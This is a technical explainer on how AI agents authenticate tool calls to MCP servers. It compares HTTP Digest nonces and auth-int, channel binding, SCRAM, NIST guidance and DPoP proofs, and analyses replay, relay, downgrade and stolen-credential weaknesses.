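To illustrate the added delay, suppose a round trip takes 80 milliseconds and each tool call takes one second. An agent that makes 200 calls in 20 batches of ten takes 20 seconds with a bearer token.

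| Server's rule | How the agent sends its calls | Refused requests | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonce count | batches of ten, one nonce | 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| one-time nonces | batches of ten, repeating the refused calls | about 180 | 1.6 seconds |
| one-time nonces | one call at a time, using `nextnonce` | 1 | about 180 seconds |

If the server used one-time nonces but didn't send `nextnonce`, an agent making calls one at a time would also need a new challenge for each, adding 16 seconds over 200 calls. These delays are small compared with the model's inference time, except for the three minutes the agent loses by giving up parallel calls. For a single server, the nonce count is therefore the best of digest's options.

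The nonce count is much less convenient with several servers. Suppose a load balancer sends each request at random to one of four identical copies of a server. If the copies share a secret but keep separate records, each accepts the others' nonces, and a captured request can work once on each of the three copies that haven't seen it. Apache had this problem in clusters. If each copy has its own secret, it refuses any nonce that another copy issued. The agent's retry also goes to a random copy, so the agent would need four attempts on average to get one call through.

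Operators can avoid both outcomes by having the load balancer send all of an agent's requests to the same copy, but a copy that crashes then loses its records. Alternatively, the copies can share one database of counts, but every call then has to wait for that database, which can also fail. DPoP, the OAuth standard in which the client signs a proof for each request, has a server nonce and a unique identifier for every proof, and servers that want to catch a repeated proof face the same choice.

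The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so any copy of a tool server can answer any request without knowing what came before, and operators no longer need shared memory for MCP itself. Tracking counts or used nonces would require shared memory again. A timestamped nonce with a secret shared by all copies suits these servers best, but the server will accept a captured request until the nonce expires. An operator who wants to keep the server stateless can only shorten the nonce's lifetime, which means refusing more calls from agents that pause.

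### Retries

A request can also arrive twice for innocent reasons. Suppose the cabin server books the cabin, but the connection drops before the agent gets the reply. The agent doesn't know whether the booking went through, so it sends the request again.

If the agent's HTTP software resends exactly the same bytes, the nonce count (`nc`) is unchanged, so a server that tracks it refuses the request as a replay. The server would normally reply with a new nonce and `stale=true`. The client then computes a new response, as the standard intends, and the server books a second cabin. The replay check and authentication both worked correctly, since the agent does hold the secret. "HTTP Digest Access Authentication" (Shekh-Yusef et al.) doesn't discuss this case.

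An agent program may also repeat a failed call under its own retry rule, or report the timeout to the model, which then calls the same tool with the same arguments. Either way, the server receives a new request with a new count and a valid response, just as it would if the user had wanted two cabins. Authentication can't distinguish these cases because it establishes who sent a request, and the same agent sent all of them.

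Payment services commonly use identifiers to prevent a retry from repeating an action. The client creates an identifier for the action before its first attempt and sends the same one with every retry. The server stores the identifier with the result, and if it receives the identifier again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. This works only if the component that decides to retry reuses the identifier. If the agent program creates a new one each time the model calls a tool, a model that calls book_cabin again after a timeout can still book twice. The server also has to keep identifiers for as long as a retry might arrive, which could be hours, while a nonce usually lasts minutes.

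An identifier like this would also limit the damage from a replay, because an exact copy of the booking request would only return the first booking's result. But that result may contain the guest's name and address, so the server still needs to refuse the copy.

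## Tying a response to the right server and the right request

Nonces and counts let a server recognise a request it has already received. They don't show whether the agent meant the request for that server, or whether the body still contains the booking the agent asked for. Digest ties a response to a server only through the realm, and to a request mainly through its method and address, and both ties are weak for an agent that uses MCP.

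### Impostors and relays

The hash has no separate input for the host name. The `uri` in A2 is usually just a path such as `/mcp`, which many servers share. RFC 7616 therefore advises operators to put the host name in the realm and to choose a realm that their users won't meet anywhere else. But the client copies the realm from the challenge, and the RFC doesn't require it to compare the realm with the address it connected to, so an impostor can send the real server's realm.

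Suppose an agent tries to reach cabins.example.com without HTTPS and connects to an attacker's machine instead. The machine gets a challenge from the real server, passes it to the agent, and sends the agent's response back to the server. The server accepts the response because it has the right realm, a fresh nonce and a count of 1. This is a relay attack, in which an attacker passes messages between two parties as if they were connected directly. Replay checks don't catch it because the server receives the response only once. The client nonce doesn't help either, because the attacker forwards it with the response.

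HTTPS stops this relay. The agent checks the server's certificate before it sends the request, and the impostor has no valid certificate for cabins.example.com.

HTTPS doesn't stop a server that the agent contacts on purpose from relaying another server's challenge. Suppose the user has also connected the agent to a weather server, which has a valid certificate for its own address but a dishonest operator. The weather server could pass the agent a challenge from the cabin server. If the agent has a different password for each server, it hashes the weather password and the cabin server rejects the response. If the user chose the same username and password for both, the response is correct, because the realm and nonce came from the cabin server.

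OAuth logins have a similar problem when one agent deals with many servers. According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, the July changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) responded to concern about "mix-up" attacks, in which a client attributes one authorization server's reply to another. MCP now requires the client to record which authorization server it started the login with. If the reply names its sender, the client must check that name against its record before it hands over the temporary code. The rules only recommend that authorization servers include their name, so a client still goes ahead when a server neither sends one nor advertises that it will. After login, MCP's audience rule limits the token to one server.

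### Downgrades to Basic

On an unencrypted connection, an attacker can use a downgrade to get the client's password, whereas a relay gives them only one response. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues describe how someone in the middle could add a weak login scheme to the server's list and hope that the client picks it, or replace the whole list with a request for Basic, the attack that Yasskin raised in the Chromium discussion. The attacker could then use the password to log in to the real server, which would receive an ordinary digest login. The RFC suggests that an attacker could get between the client and server by offering gullible users a "free" proxy caching service.

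A client must choose the strongest scheme it understands, which protects it if an attacker only adds a weak one. The rule does not help if the attacker removes every scheme except Basic. When the server itself offers several schemes, the login is only as strong as the weakest of them.

The RFC's other suggestions mostly assume a person at a browser. The browser could show which scheme it is about to use, or remember the strongest scheme a server has requested and warn before using a weaker one. An unattended agent has nobody to read the warning, so the remaining suggestion, configuring the client to require digest, is easier for it to follow. In curl, the `--digest` option does this. The `--anyauth` option instead picks the best scheme on offer, so a forged challenge that offers only Basic would lead curl to use Basic.

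### Nonces chosen by an attacker

A hostile server, or anyone who can alter the challenge, can choose the nonce that the client hashes. This is called a chosen-plaintext attack. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues knew of no way to use it to break the hash functions, but it makes passwords easier to guess because the attacker can compute the responses for likely passwords once and use them against many clients.

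An attacker could compute responses for candidate passwords in advance, but the client nonce defeats this attack. Alternatively, they could send the same nonce to many clients, collect the responses, and test each candidate password against all of them in one pass. The RFC's reasoning implies that an attacker with 1,000 responses would find the first password about 1,000 times sooner than with one.

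Both attacks are narrower than the RFC's description suggests. A1 contains the username, so users with different names produce different responses even if they have the same password, and a single guess covers only clients that share a username. That could still be a lot of clients, since many devices have an account called "admin".

The cnonce defeats both attacks, but some programs still answer older challenges that don't call for one. Requests, a popular Python library for HTTP, uses the 1997 formula, which has no cnonce, whenever a challenge has no `qop` field. A hostile server can therefore omit the field to get a response with no client randomness. This matters little if the secret is as random as the RFC recommends.

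### What HTTPS adds, and channel binding

Shekh-Yusef and colleagues point out that digest authentication provides no encryption and that an attacker between the client and server can change most of the headers in an exchange. They recommend HTTPS, which detects such changes and authenticates the server, so an outsider can't replace the digest challenge with a Basic one or choose the nonce.

These protections apply to the connection, but a digest response contains no value from it. If a response leaks from one encrypted connection, through a gateway's log or a relay by the weather server, it is just as valid on another. Some standards prevent this with channel binding, which ties the proof to one connection. Both ends derive a value from the connection, and the client includes it in its proof. In a relay, the client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the server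 produce different values, so the server refuses the proof.

The value has to be hard for an attacker to reproduce. *Channel Bindings for TLS* (Altman, Williams and Zhu, 2010) defines several such values for TLS, the encryption protocol beneath HTTPS. One of them, tls-server-end-point, is a hash of the server's certificate. Another, tls-unique, comes from the messages that set up the connection. Researchers later found a "triple handshake" attack that could give two connections the same tls-unique value. In July 2022 the IETF published *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (Whited, 2022), which defines a replacement, tls-exporter, and makes it the default for versions after TLS 1.2. The change also applies to SCRAM, a family of password-based challenge-response logins for services such as mail servers and databases. SCRAM can therefore prove knowledge of a password in a way that works on only one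 connection, which digest under RFC 7616 can't do.

A recent HTTP scheme relies on the connection for freshness as well. Schinazi, Oliver and Hoyland (2025), in *The Concealed HTTP Authentication Scheme*, wanted clients to log in to pages whose existence the server keeps secret. A server that sends a challenge gives the secret away, so theirs sends none. The login works like this:

1. The client has a key pair, and the server has a list of public keys that it accepts.
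2. The client derives 48 bytes from the keys of the current TLS connection. The calculation also takes in the public key, the host name, the port and the realm, if there is one.
3. The client signs the first 32 bytes, along with some fixed text, and sends the signature in the Authorization header. It sends the other 16 bytes as they are.
4. The server derives the same 48 bytes from its own end, compares the last 16 and checks the signature.

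Someone who copies this header can't use it on another connection, because the 48 bytes there are different. But the proof is only as fresh as the connection, which may have been open for hours, and a server that wants a newer proof has to make the client reconnect. The calculation also leaves out the method, path and body, so the same header is valid for every request on the connection, whether the client is reading a page or deleting one. A digest response is specific to a method and an address but not to a connection.

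### Two MCP calls with the same hash inputs

On an ordinary web API, the method and address that A2 covers under `auth` largely identify what a request does. A client might read a cabin's details with `GET /cabins/12` and cancel a booking with `DELETE /bookings/1041`. These requests have different A2 values, so a response computed for one won't work for the other.

MCP doesn't work this way. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client's POSTs all go to a single address, and the name of the tool and its arguments are in the body, in a format called JSON-RPC. Here are the bodies of two calls to the cabin server, shortened, with invented tool names:

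```
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"check_availability","arguments":{"cabin":"12"}}}

{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":8,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"cancel_booking","arguments":{"booking":"1041"}}}
```

Under `auth`, A2 is the same string for both calls:

```
POST:/mcp
```

Under `auth-int`, the hash of the body makes the two values different:

```
POST:/mcp:H(body)
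```

The complete list of inputs, assuming that the agent sends both calls under one nonce, looks like this:

| Input to the hash | Under `auth` | Under `auth-int` |
|---|---|---|
| username, realm, password | same | same |
| nonce | same | same |
| nc and cnonce | different, but unrelated to the tool | different, but unrelated to the tool |
| qop | same | same |
| method | same (POST) | same (POST) |
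| uri | same (`/mcp`) | same (`/mcp`) |
| body | not in the hash | different |

nc and cnonce arrive in the same header as the response, so they can't show which body the client wrote. Under `auth`, someone who controls a machine between the client and the server could replace the body of the availability check with the cancellation and forward it. The server would find a correct response, a valid nonce and an unused count, and cancel the booking.

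To stop an attacker from reusing a valid header with a different body, Shekh-Yusef and colleagues suggest limited-use nonces, `auth-int`, or both. Limited-use nonces are enough against an attacker who copies a request after the server has received it. Only `auth-int` works against an attacker who changes the request before it arrives, because the server then receives only one request with that nonce count and replay checks don't detect the change.

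On an MCP server, a digest response under `auth` authenticates little more than "one POST to `/mcp`", because it covers the method and address but not the body. That is still better than a reusable bearer token. DPoP proofs have the same gap, while HTTP message signatures can include a hash of the body.

MCP sometimes puts a person's decision in the body too. When a tool needs the user's input, the server returns a list of questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers added. `auth` doesn't protect these answers, so if a server asks the user to confirm a booking cancellation, an attacker could change a "no" to a "yes" in transit.

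### Headers that repeat the tool name

The July revision adds the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which repeat the message type and the tool's name. Previously, a gateway had to parse the body to find out which tool a request called, as Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains. A server can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. In one of the specification's examples, the `region` argument of a database tool called `execute_sql` is copied into the `Mcp-Param-Region` header.

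Digest doesn't cover any of these headers, even with `auth-int`. A separate MCP rule protects them by requiring any server that reads the body to compare it with the headers and refuse the request with error -32020 if they differ. The rule exists because a load balancer might route a request by its header while the server acts on its body.

Under `auth`, an attacker who swaps the body can change `Mcp-Name` to match, so the server's comparison succeeds. Changing the body under `auth-int` invalidates the response, so the attacker can't make the body match a changed `Mcp-Name`, and the server refuses the request. Together, `auth-int` and MCP's rule therefore protect the copied headers too, although neither standard mentions the other. An attacker can still change headers that have no copy in the body, such as `Accept` and `Origin`.

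The headers also omit some of the body's content. In the `execute_sql` example, the tool name and region are copied into the headers but the query isn't. A query that lists the users table and one that deletes it would have identical MCP headers, so even a scheme that covered every header could not distinguish them unless it also covered the body.

### Who supports `auth-int`

Protection for the body depends on both sides supporting `auth-int`, and much of the common software doesn't.

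- **Chrome.** The digest code in Chromium (2011), which developers have since updated for SHA-256, has a comment that `auth-int` is not supported. In an earlier change, cbentzel, in *auth-int qop is ignored for Digest authentication*, made the browser use a different login scheme if a server's digest challenge offers only `auth-int`. If the server also offers Basic, that scheme may well be Basic, so a server that insists on stronger digest could end up with the plain password.
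- **Firefox.** The request came from emanuel.abb, in *Digest authentication with integrity protection*, who ran an embedded web server that was too slow for encryption. It stayed open for about fourteen years before Mozilla closed it as something it wouldn't fix.
- **Python clients.** Requests can only compute `auth`. Where the code for `auth-int` should be, there is a note to add it, and the function returns nothing. aiohttp, another Python library, supports both options.
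- **Apache's web server.** The manual for version 2.4 lists `auth-int` as a setting, but Apache adds that it "is not implemented yet".

Agents rarely send tool calls through a browser's login code, so support in HTTP libraries matters more than support in Chrome or Firefox. An agent written with aiohttp could use `auth-int` if the server supported it. An agent written with Requests would use `auth` whenever the server allowed it and fail to log in otherwise.

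An attacker on an unencrypted connection can also remove `auth-int` from a challenge that offers both `auth` and `auth-int`. The client then answers with `auth`, which the server accepts because it offered it. The response covers the option the client chose but not the list it chose from, so it doesn't show the server that the list was changed.

With `auth-int`, the server's optional `rspauth` value includes a hash of the reply's body, which the client can check. This fits MCP poorly when the server streams its reply, with progress messages before the final result, because it can't hash the whole body until the stream ends. RFC 7616 lets the server send the value in a trailer, after the body, but by then the agent may have acted on the earlier messages. A subscription to change notifications can stay open indefinitely, and the client gets no value to check until it closes.

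### Gateways

RFC 7616 requires proxies to forward the digest headers unchanged. A proxy that requires its own login uses a separate pair of headers, so a client can authenticate to the proxy and the server independently. If a proxy rewrites the address, the server must check that the new address and the `uri` field identify the same resource, and should answer 400 if they don't. For example, if a gateway receives calls at `/cabins/mcp` and forwards them to `/mcp` on the cabin server, the agent will have hashed `/cabins/mcp`. The cabin server must be configured to treat the two paths as the same resource, or it will refuse every call.

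A gateway that ends the encrypted connection can read and change the body. Under `auth`, the server can't detect a change. Under `auth-int` it can, but it can't distinguish an attack from harmless reformatting. A gateway that parses the JSON and writes it out again might drop a space after a colon, which changes the hash, so the server rejects the call even though its meaning is the same. The July headers may help, since a gateway that only needs the tool's name can read it from `Mcp-Name` and forward the body unchanged. A gateway that filters or edits arguments still has to change the body.

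Channel binding has the opposite problem. It detects a second connection, and a gateway that ends the client's connection always opens another to the server. To allow for this, Schinazi and colleagues have the gateway calculate the 48 bytes from its connection with the client and send them to the server in an extra header. The server must trust the gateway to send the right bytes and ignore the header from anyone else, and the gateway must not pass on a copy from the client. With tls-server-end-point, the server would need to know which certificate the gateway shows to clients.

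| Type of proof | Gateway decrypts and forwards without changes | Gateway changes the path | Gateway changes the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| digest with `auth` | server accepts | server refuses, unless it knows both paths | server accepts |
| digest with `auth-int` | server accepts | server refuses, unless it knows both paths | server refuses |
| Concealed signature | server accepts only if it gets the 48 bytes from a gateway it trusts | server accepts, on the same condition | server accepts, on the same condition |

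Kasselman and colleagues discuss the same trade-off for agents in a draft that the IETF's workload identity working group had adopted by September 2026. With mutual TLS, the client and server both present certificates when the connection opens. This gives strong channel binding, but the agent's identity gets no further than the first gateway. A proof inside the request can pass through gateways, but a thief may be able to relay or replay it. The draft lists the usual ways to limit that risk: short lifetimes, audience restrictions, nonces or unique identifiers, and proofs that cover the details of the request. Under `auth`, the only request details that digest covers are the method and address, which are the same for every MCP call to a given server.

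## Choosing and storing the shared secret

A digest response proves who sent a request only while nobody but the agent and the server knows the secret. An attacker can try to guess the secret from a captured response or steal the server's copy. Unlike most people, an agent can use a secret that nobody could guess, but this doesn't help if someone steals the server's copy.

### Guessing from a captured response

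Anyone with one captured header can test passwords against it without contacting the server, so the server can't count the failures or lock the account. Shekh-Yusef and colleagues nevertheless discuss this under "online" dictionary attacks, where the only remedy they give is for the server to stop users from choosing passwords found in a dictionary.

Each guess takes two hash computations, one for H(A1) and one for the response, because H(A2) stays the same. Attackers can now compute many billions of hashes per second, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in to online services. At an assumed 10 billion guesses per second, trying every possibility would take:

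| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| a password from a list of common ones | 100 million | 0.01 seconds |
| up to six lowercase letters | 321 million | 0.03 seconds |
| eight random lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | under 5 minutes |
| 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²¹ years |

RFC 7616 mentions reports of attackers searching all passwords of six or fewer letters "in a few hours", so its estimate of their speed is out of date.

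If clients add no cnonce, an attacker can also spread the work over many victims, using the precomputed table or the batch attack described earlier. At today's speeds the table hardly helps, since an attacker can recompute its 100 million responses faster than most disks could read its 3.2 gigabytes. A cnonce forces the attacker to repeat the work for every response, but 1,000 captured responses still take only about ten seconds, so it does little to protect anyone with a common password.

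A random 128-bit secret defeats all of these attacks. On average an attacker finds it after trying half the values:

```
2^128 / 2            = 1.7 × 10^38 guesses
1.7 × 10^38 / 10^10  = 1.7 × 10^28 seconds
                     = 5.4 × 10^20 years
```

The chance that the RFC's table contains it is about 3 in 10³¹. If the attacker collected 1,000 responses to the same nonce, each from a client with its own random secret, they would find the first secret 1,000 times sooner, but that would still take 5.4 × 10¹⁷ years.

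Shekh-Yusef and colleagues suggest such secrets for automated web services. Written in hexadecimal, one is 32 characters long, and an agent program can read it from storage as easily as it reads an API key. Agents are therefore much better placed on this weakness than people, who choose much weaker passwords. NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password that someone uses without a second factor. Mufasa's password, "Circle of Life", has 14, and because it is a song title it is probably on attackers' lists.

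Digest doesn't enforce this advantage. A developer can put a memorable password in an agent's configuration, and a server that receives only H(A1) can't check how strong the password is. The simplest safeguard is for the service to generate the secret itself, as services already do with API keys.

### Why a stolen H(A1) is enough

In an ordinary password login, the client sends the password, and the server hashes it and compares the result with a stored hash. A thief can't log in by sending a stolen hash as the password, because the server hashes it again. In digest authentication, the client does the hashing, so a thief who has the stored hash, H(A1), can answer any challenge from that server without the password.

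Shekh-Yusef and colleagues conclude that operators must guard the file of H(A1) values as if it contained unencrypted passwords, since each value effectively works as a password for its realm.

The realm limits the damage. Suppose an agent uses the same username and secret at the cabin server and the weather server. The cabin server stores the hash of

```
agent-7:cabins.example.com:secret
```

and the weather server stores the hash of

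```
agent-7:weather.example.com:secret
```

A thief who steals the cabin server's hash can't use it directly at the weather server, because the two servers have different realm names. If both operators had kept a default name such as "mcp", the two hashes would be identical. Even with different realm names, a thief can guess a weak password from the stolen hash and then log in to both servers. A random secret prevents this, so the theft exposes only the cabin server.

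So a random secret protects the other servers, but the thief can still log in to the server whose file was stolen. A server that accepts API keys can avoid this by storing only a hash of each key, because login requires the key itself and a thief can't log in with the hash. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, requires services to hash a similar kind of secret, the recovery codes they issue to people. An ordinary hash is enough for codes with at least 112 bits of strength, but weaker codes need a random salt and a deliberately slow hash. Digest protects the secret on the network, but the server can't store only a hash of H(A1) because it needs the value itself to check each response.

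Smithery.ai hosts MCP servers for other people. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research on credentials for software, reports that a flaw there in 2025 gave the security firm GitGuardian a working token that controlled more than 3,000 hosted servers and the API keys that clients sent to them. If those clients had used digest, they would not have sent any keys, but each server would have needed its clients' H(A1) values, and whoever controlled the servers could have copied those.

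H(A1) also falls short of NIST's rules for stored passwords, which require a salt of at least 32 bits and a hashing scheme that makes each guess take substantial computation. The username and realm give users with the same password different hashes, but an attacker can know both in advance, and H(A1) takes only one fast hash to compute. It makes more sense to treat H(A1) as a shared key, which NIST's rules allow only the software components that need it to read. On a tool server, that would be the code that checks logins, not the tools that agents call.

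### How SCRAM avoids storing a usable key

SCRAM, the family of logins used by mail servers and databases, addresses this problem. Newman, Menon-Sen and colleagues (2010), in *Salted Challenge Response Authentication Mechanism (SCRAM) SASL and GSS-API Mechanisms*, designed it so that the server's stored data is not enough by itself to log in.

When the account is created, someone picks a random salt and an iteration count, which is 4,096 in the RFC's example. The computation below uses HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a key, and H is again an ordinary hash:

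```
SaltedPassword = HMAC repeated 4,096 times over password and salt
ClientKey      = HMAC(SaltedPassword, "Client Key")
StoredKey      = H(ClientKey)
ServerKey      = HMAC(SaltedPassword, "Server Key")
```

The server keeps the salt, the iteration count, StoredKey and ServerKey. It does not keep the password or ClientKey. A login then goes like this:

1. The client sends its username and a random nonce.
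2. The server adds its own random characters to the nonce and returns it with the salt and the iteration count.
3. The client computes ClientKey and StoredKey from the password. It uses StoredKey to compute an HMAC over the messages exchanged so far, and the result is called ClientSignature.
4. The client combines ClientKey with ClientSignature by XOR, an operation that anyone can undo if they have one of the two inputs, and sends the result as its proof.
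5. The server computes ClientSignature from its own StoredKey and uses it to undo the XOR, which gives it ClientKey. It hashes ClientKey and checks that the result equals StoredKey.
6. The server sends an HMAC made with ServerKey, which the client checks in turn.

A thief who has the server's file can compute ClientSignature but not ClientKey, because StoredKey is a hash of ClientKey and the hash can't be reversed. Without ClientKey, the thief can't produce a valid proof.

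The protection fails if the thief also sees one login, because they can then undo the XOR as the server does, recover ClientKey and log in from then on. Newman and colleagues add that the thief could also get the proof by impersonating the server. ClientKey works at every server where the user has the same password, salt, iteration count and hash function, which is why they want random salts. HTTPS hides logins from outsiders, but a gateway that decrypts and logs agents' requests would record the proofs. An intruder who stays on the running server can also collect each ClientKey as the server recovers it.

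SCRAM doesn't protect weak passwords either. The salt makes the attacker guess each user's password separately, and the 4,096 rounds make each guess roughly 4,000 times slower than with digest. At the speed assumed above, trying the list of 100 million common passwords would still take only about 40 seconds. The server doesn't have the password, so the operator can't raise the iteration count later unless users reset their passwords. A hostile server can also send a huge count to keep the client busy. For an agent with a random 128-bit secret, the rounds add work with no real benefit, although the agent can store the computed keys to avoid repeating that work.

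| What the server stores | Thief has the file only | Thief has the file and one recorded login |
|---|---|---|
| API key in plain text | can log in | can log in |
| hash of a random API key | can't log in | can log in, since the recorded request contains the key |
| digest's H(A1) | can log in to that realm | can log in to that realm |
| SCRAM's StoredKey and ServerKey, random secret | can't log in | can log in |

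### SCRAM over HTTP

*Salted Challenge Response HTTP Authentication Mechanism* (Melnikov, 2016) adapted SCRAM for the web. Melnikov wrote that digest had "failed widespread deployment", and he wanted a scheme that was easier to implement. The IETF published the result as an experiment, not a standard.

In his example, the client sends its request three times. The server refuses the first request, answers the second, which carries the username and a nonce, with the salt and its own part of the nonce, and returns the page after checking the proof in the third. A client that starts the login without waiting for a refusal saves one round trip. Later logins can take a single round trip if the server includes a fresh value in its challenge. The client combines this value with a counter, which starts at the iteration count and rises by one after each successful login, and the server treats a repeated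 count as a replay. Taken literally, this rule doesn't suit an agent that sends ten calls at once, because the counter rises only after a success and all ten calls would have the same count.

The HTTP version also leaves out SCRAM's channel binding, so the proof isn't tied to one encrypted connection. The proof covers the username, nonces, salt and iteration count, but not the request's method, address or body. An attacker who intercepts a proof before the server receives it could therefore attach it to a different request. Digest with `auth` covers the method and address, which helps only slightly with MCP because every call has the same ones. Digest with `auth-int` also covers the body. SCRAM over HTTP improves on digest's storage of the secret but lacks this body protection, which a tool call needs most.

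### NIST's current guidance

The glossary of NIST's July 2025 guidelines defines the subject of a login as a natural person, so the guidelines set no rules for agents. They are still a useful benchmark because they rank logins in three levels of assurance and specify what each level must withstand.

NIST requires replay resistance at the two higher levels, meaning that nobody can practically log in by recording and resending an earlier login. It names nonces and challenges as a way to achieve this. An encrypted connection isn't enough, because an attacker could steal the client's answer before it enters the connection. Passwords fail because the client sends the same thing every time, and API keys would fail for the same reason. Digest should pass if the server checks its nonces properly, but the libsoup server code would fail because it accepted nonces it had never issued.

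For key-based logins, the nonce must have at least 64 bits and the key at least 112 bits of strength. The 128-bit secret that the RFC recommends exceeds the key minimum.

The guidelines also cover break-ins at the server, which NIST calls the verifier. At the highest level, NIST requires public-key cryptography so that a break-in doesn't expose the client's secret. This rules out digest and SCRAM. Earlier editions listed this protection as a separate requirement, "verifier compromise resistance". The 2025 edition drops the name because the property generally follows from the type of credential. An operator who chooses digest accepts that someone who steals the server's credential file can log in.

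### Forty agents and twenty-five servers

A company with 40 agents that all use the same 25 tool servers needs a separate secret for each pair if it wants to keep every leak as small as possible:

```
40 agents × 25 servers = 1,000 secrets
```

The agent stores each secret and the server stores either the secret or H(A1), which makes 2,000 copies to protect. A new agent needs 25 secrets and a new server needs 40. If the company replaces every secret after 90 days, it makes about 4,000 replacements a year, or 11 a day. RFC 7616 doesn't help, because it doesn't specify how the two sides agree on a password.

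Replacing the secret can also interrupt work. If the server changes its H(A1) before the agent has the new secret, it will reject the agent's next call as it would any wrong password, and an unattended agent may stop.

The company could instead give each agent one random secret for all 25 servers, and give each server only the H(A1) for its own realm. This reduces the number of secrets to 40, but someone still has to install 1,000 hashes. It also lets a dishonest weather server carry out the relay attack again. With public-key authentication, each agent could use one key pair everywhere and the servers would store no secrets.

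The easiest option is to use one secret for everything. Early MCP deployments often used a single shared API key, according to NHI Mgmt Group, which draws on a blog post by the vendor Scramble ID. With a shared key, the server can't distinguish one agent from another or give them different permissions. If one agent leaks the key, cancelling it cuts off every agent.

| Arrangement | Secrets to create | If one agent leaks its secrets | Can a server tell agents apart? |
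|---|---|---|---|
| one for each pair | 1,000 | replace 25 secrets, each at one server | yes |
| one for each agent | 40 | replace 1 secret, at 25 servers | yes |
| one for everything | 1 | replace 1 secret, at 25 servers and 40 agents | no |

Digest would not fix the shared-secret arrangement even if every agent had its own username, because any agent that knows the common password can compute a valid response under any username. The server's log would list 40 different names, but if someone used `agent-7` to cancel a booking, it would prove only that the request came from somebody who had the password.

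## Signing a challenge with a private key: DPoP, workload proofs and HTTP message signatures

With a shared secret, anyone who can check a login can also perform one, so a stolen H(A1) is enough to log in. With digital signatures, the agent signs with a private key that it keeps to itself, and the server checks the signature with the public key, which can't be used to sign.

A thief who copies a server's list of public keys therefore can't log in with it. The operator still has to stop people from changing the list, since anyone who could add their own key could log in. An eavesdropper can't guess the private key from a captured answer either, because software generates the key at random instead of letting a developer choose it.

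For the company with 40 agents and 25 servers, 40 private keys would replace 1,000 shared secrets. A dishonest weather server would learn nothing it could use at the cabin server. But each server would still need a list matching keys to agents, for a total of 1,000 entries, though none would be secret. OAuth can remove the lists. The authorization server puts a hash of the agent's public key into the access token and signs the token. A tool server then needs to know only the authorization server's public key, because each agent's token identifies that agent's key.

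### How an agent gets a token tied to its key

DPoP works this way. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out to make a stolen access token useless to the thief. Their standard, RFC 9449, has the client send a proof of possession with every request, meaning fresh evidence that it holds a particular key. The basic flow has four steps:

1. The agent generates a key pair. When it asks the authorization server for a token, it adds a header called `DPoP` that contains a proof signed with the private key. The proof includes the public key.
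2. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token for that key. If the token is a JWT, a signed document that the tool server can read, it contains a hash of the public key. If the token is just an arbitrary string, the tool server can ask the authorization server for the hash.
3. For each tool call, the agent signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.
4. The tool server checks that the key in the proof matches the hash in the token.

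The authorization server's reply gives the token's type, which should be `DPoP`. If the type is `Bearer`, the token isn't tied to the key, and anyone who obtains it can use it. A client that depends on the protection must discard it.

The client can also send a hash of its public key when login starts. The authorization server then gives the token only to a client that proves it holds the matching private key. This optional step helps if someone steals both the temporary login code and the random string that PKCE uses to protect it.

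### What a proof contains

Suppose the cabin server accepted DPoP. With the token from the RFC's examples, a tool call would start like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: cabins.example.com
Authorization: DPoP Kz~8mXK1EalYznwH-LC-1fBAo.4Ljp~zsPE_NeO.gxU
DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9wK2p3dCIsImFsZyI6IkVTMjU2Iiwi...
```

The last line is the proof, cut short here. It decodes to a short preamble, which gives the signature algorithm and the agent's public key, and these fields:

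```
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://cabins.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1796472060,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo",
  "nonce": "eyJ7S_zG.eyJH0-Z.HX4w-7v"
}
```

- `jti` is a unique identifier for this proof. The RFC suggests at least 96 random bits.
- `htm` is the request's method and `htu` its address, without any query string.
- `iat` is the time when the agent made the proof, in seconds since 1970. This one is 12:01 UTC on 5 December 2026.
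- `ath` is the SHA-256 hash of the access token.
- `nonce` is a value from the server. The agent includes it only if the server has supplied one.

### The server's checks

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for a DPoP proof. Six concern the proof's form. For example, the request must have only one `DPoP` header, and the algorithm must use key pairs. The server then verifies the signature and compares the proof's method and address with those of the request. It also checks that the nonce is the one it supplied, that the proof is recent, that `ath` matches the token, and that the token belongs to the key in the proof.

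The last comparison stops someone who finds the cabin token in a log from using it. The proof contains its own public key, so anyone can generate a key pair and produce a proof with a valid signature. But the token contains the hash of the agent's public key, so the server refuses any proof not signed with the agent's private key, which that person doesn't have.

The token hash, `ath`, matters when an agent uses the same key for several people's tokens. Suppose an agent holds tokens for Ana and Ben. Without `ath`, someone who captured a request made for Ana and had Ben's token could attach the proof from that request to Ben's token, and the signature would still be valid and from the right key. With `ath`, the proof is valid only with Ana's token.

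The address in the signed proof prevents the relay that digest allowed when a user had the same password at two servers. If the weather server passes on the cabin server's nonce, the agent signs it, but the cabin server refuses the proof because it contains the weather server's address. The agent fills in the address it is calling, whereas a digest client copies the realm from the challenge.

### How the server supplies a nonce

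A DPoP client can send its first request without a challenge. If the tool server requires a nonce and the proof doesn't have one, the server rejects the request with a 401 status. The response has the error `use_dpop_nonce` in its `WWW-Authenticate` header and a nonce for the next attempt in its `DPoP-Nonce` header.

The agent makes a new proof that includes the nonce and sends the request again. It uses the same nonce for later calls until the server sends another, which can come in the header of a successful reply. Each server has its own nonces. Once a server has given a client a nonce, it must refuse proofs without one, or an attacker could leave the nonce out.

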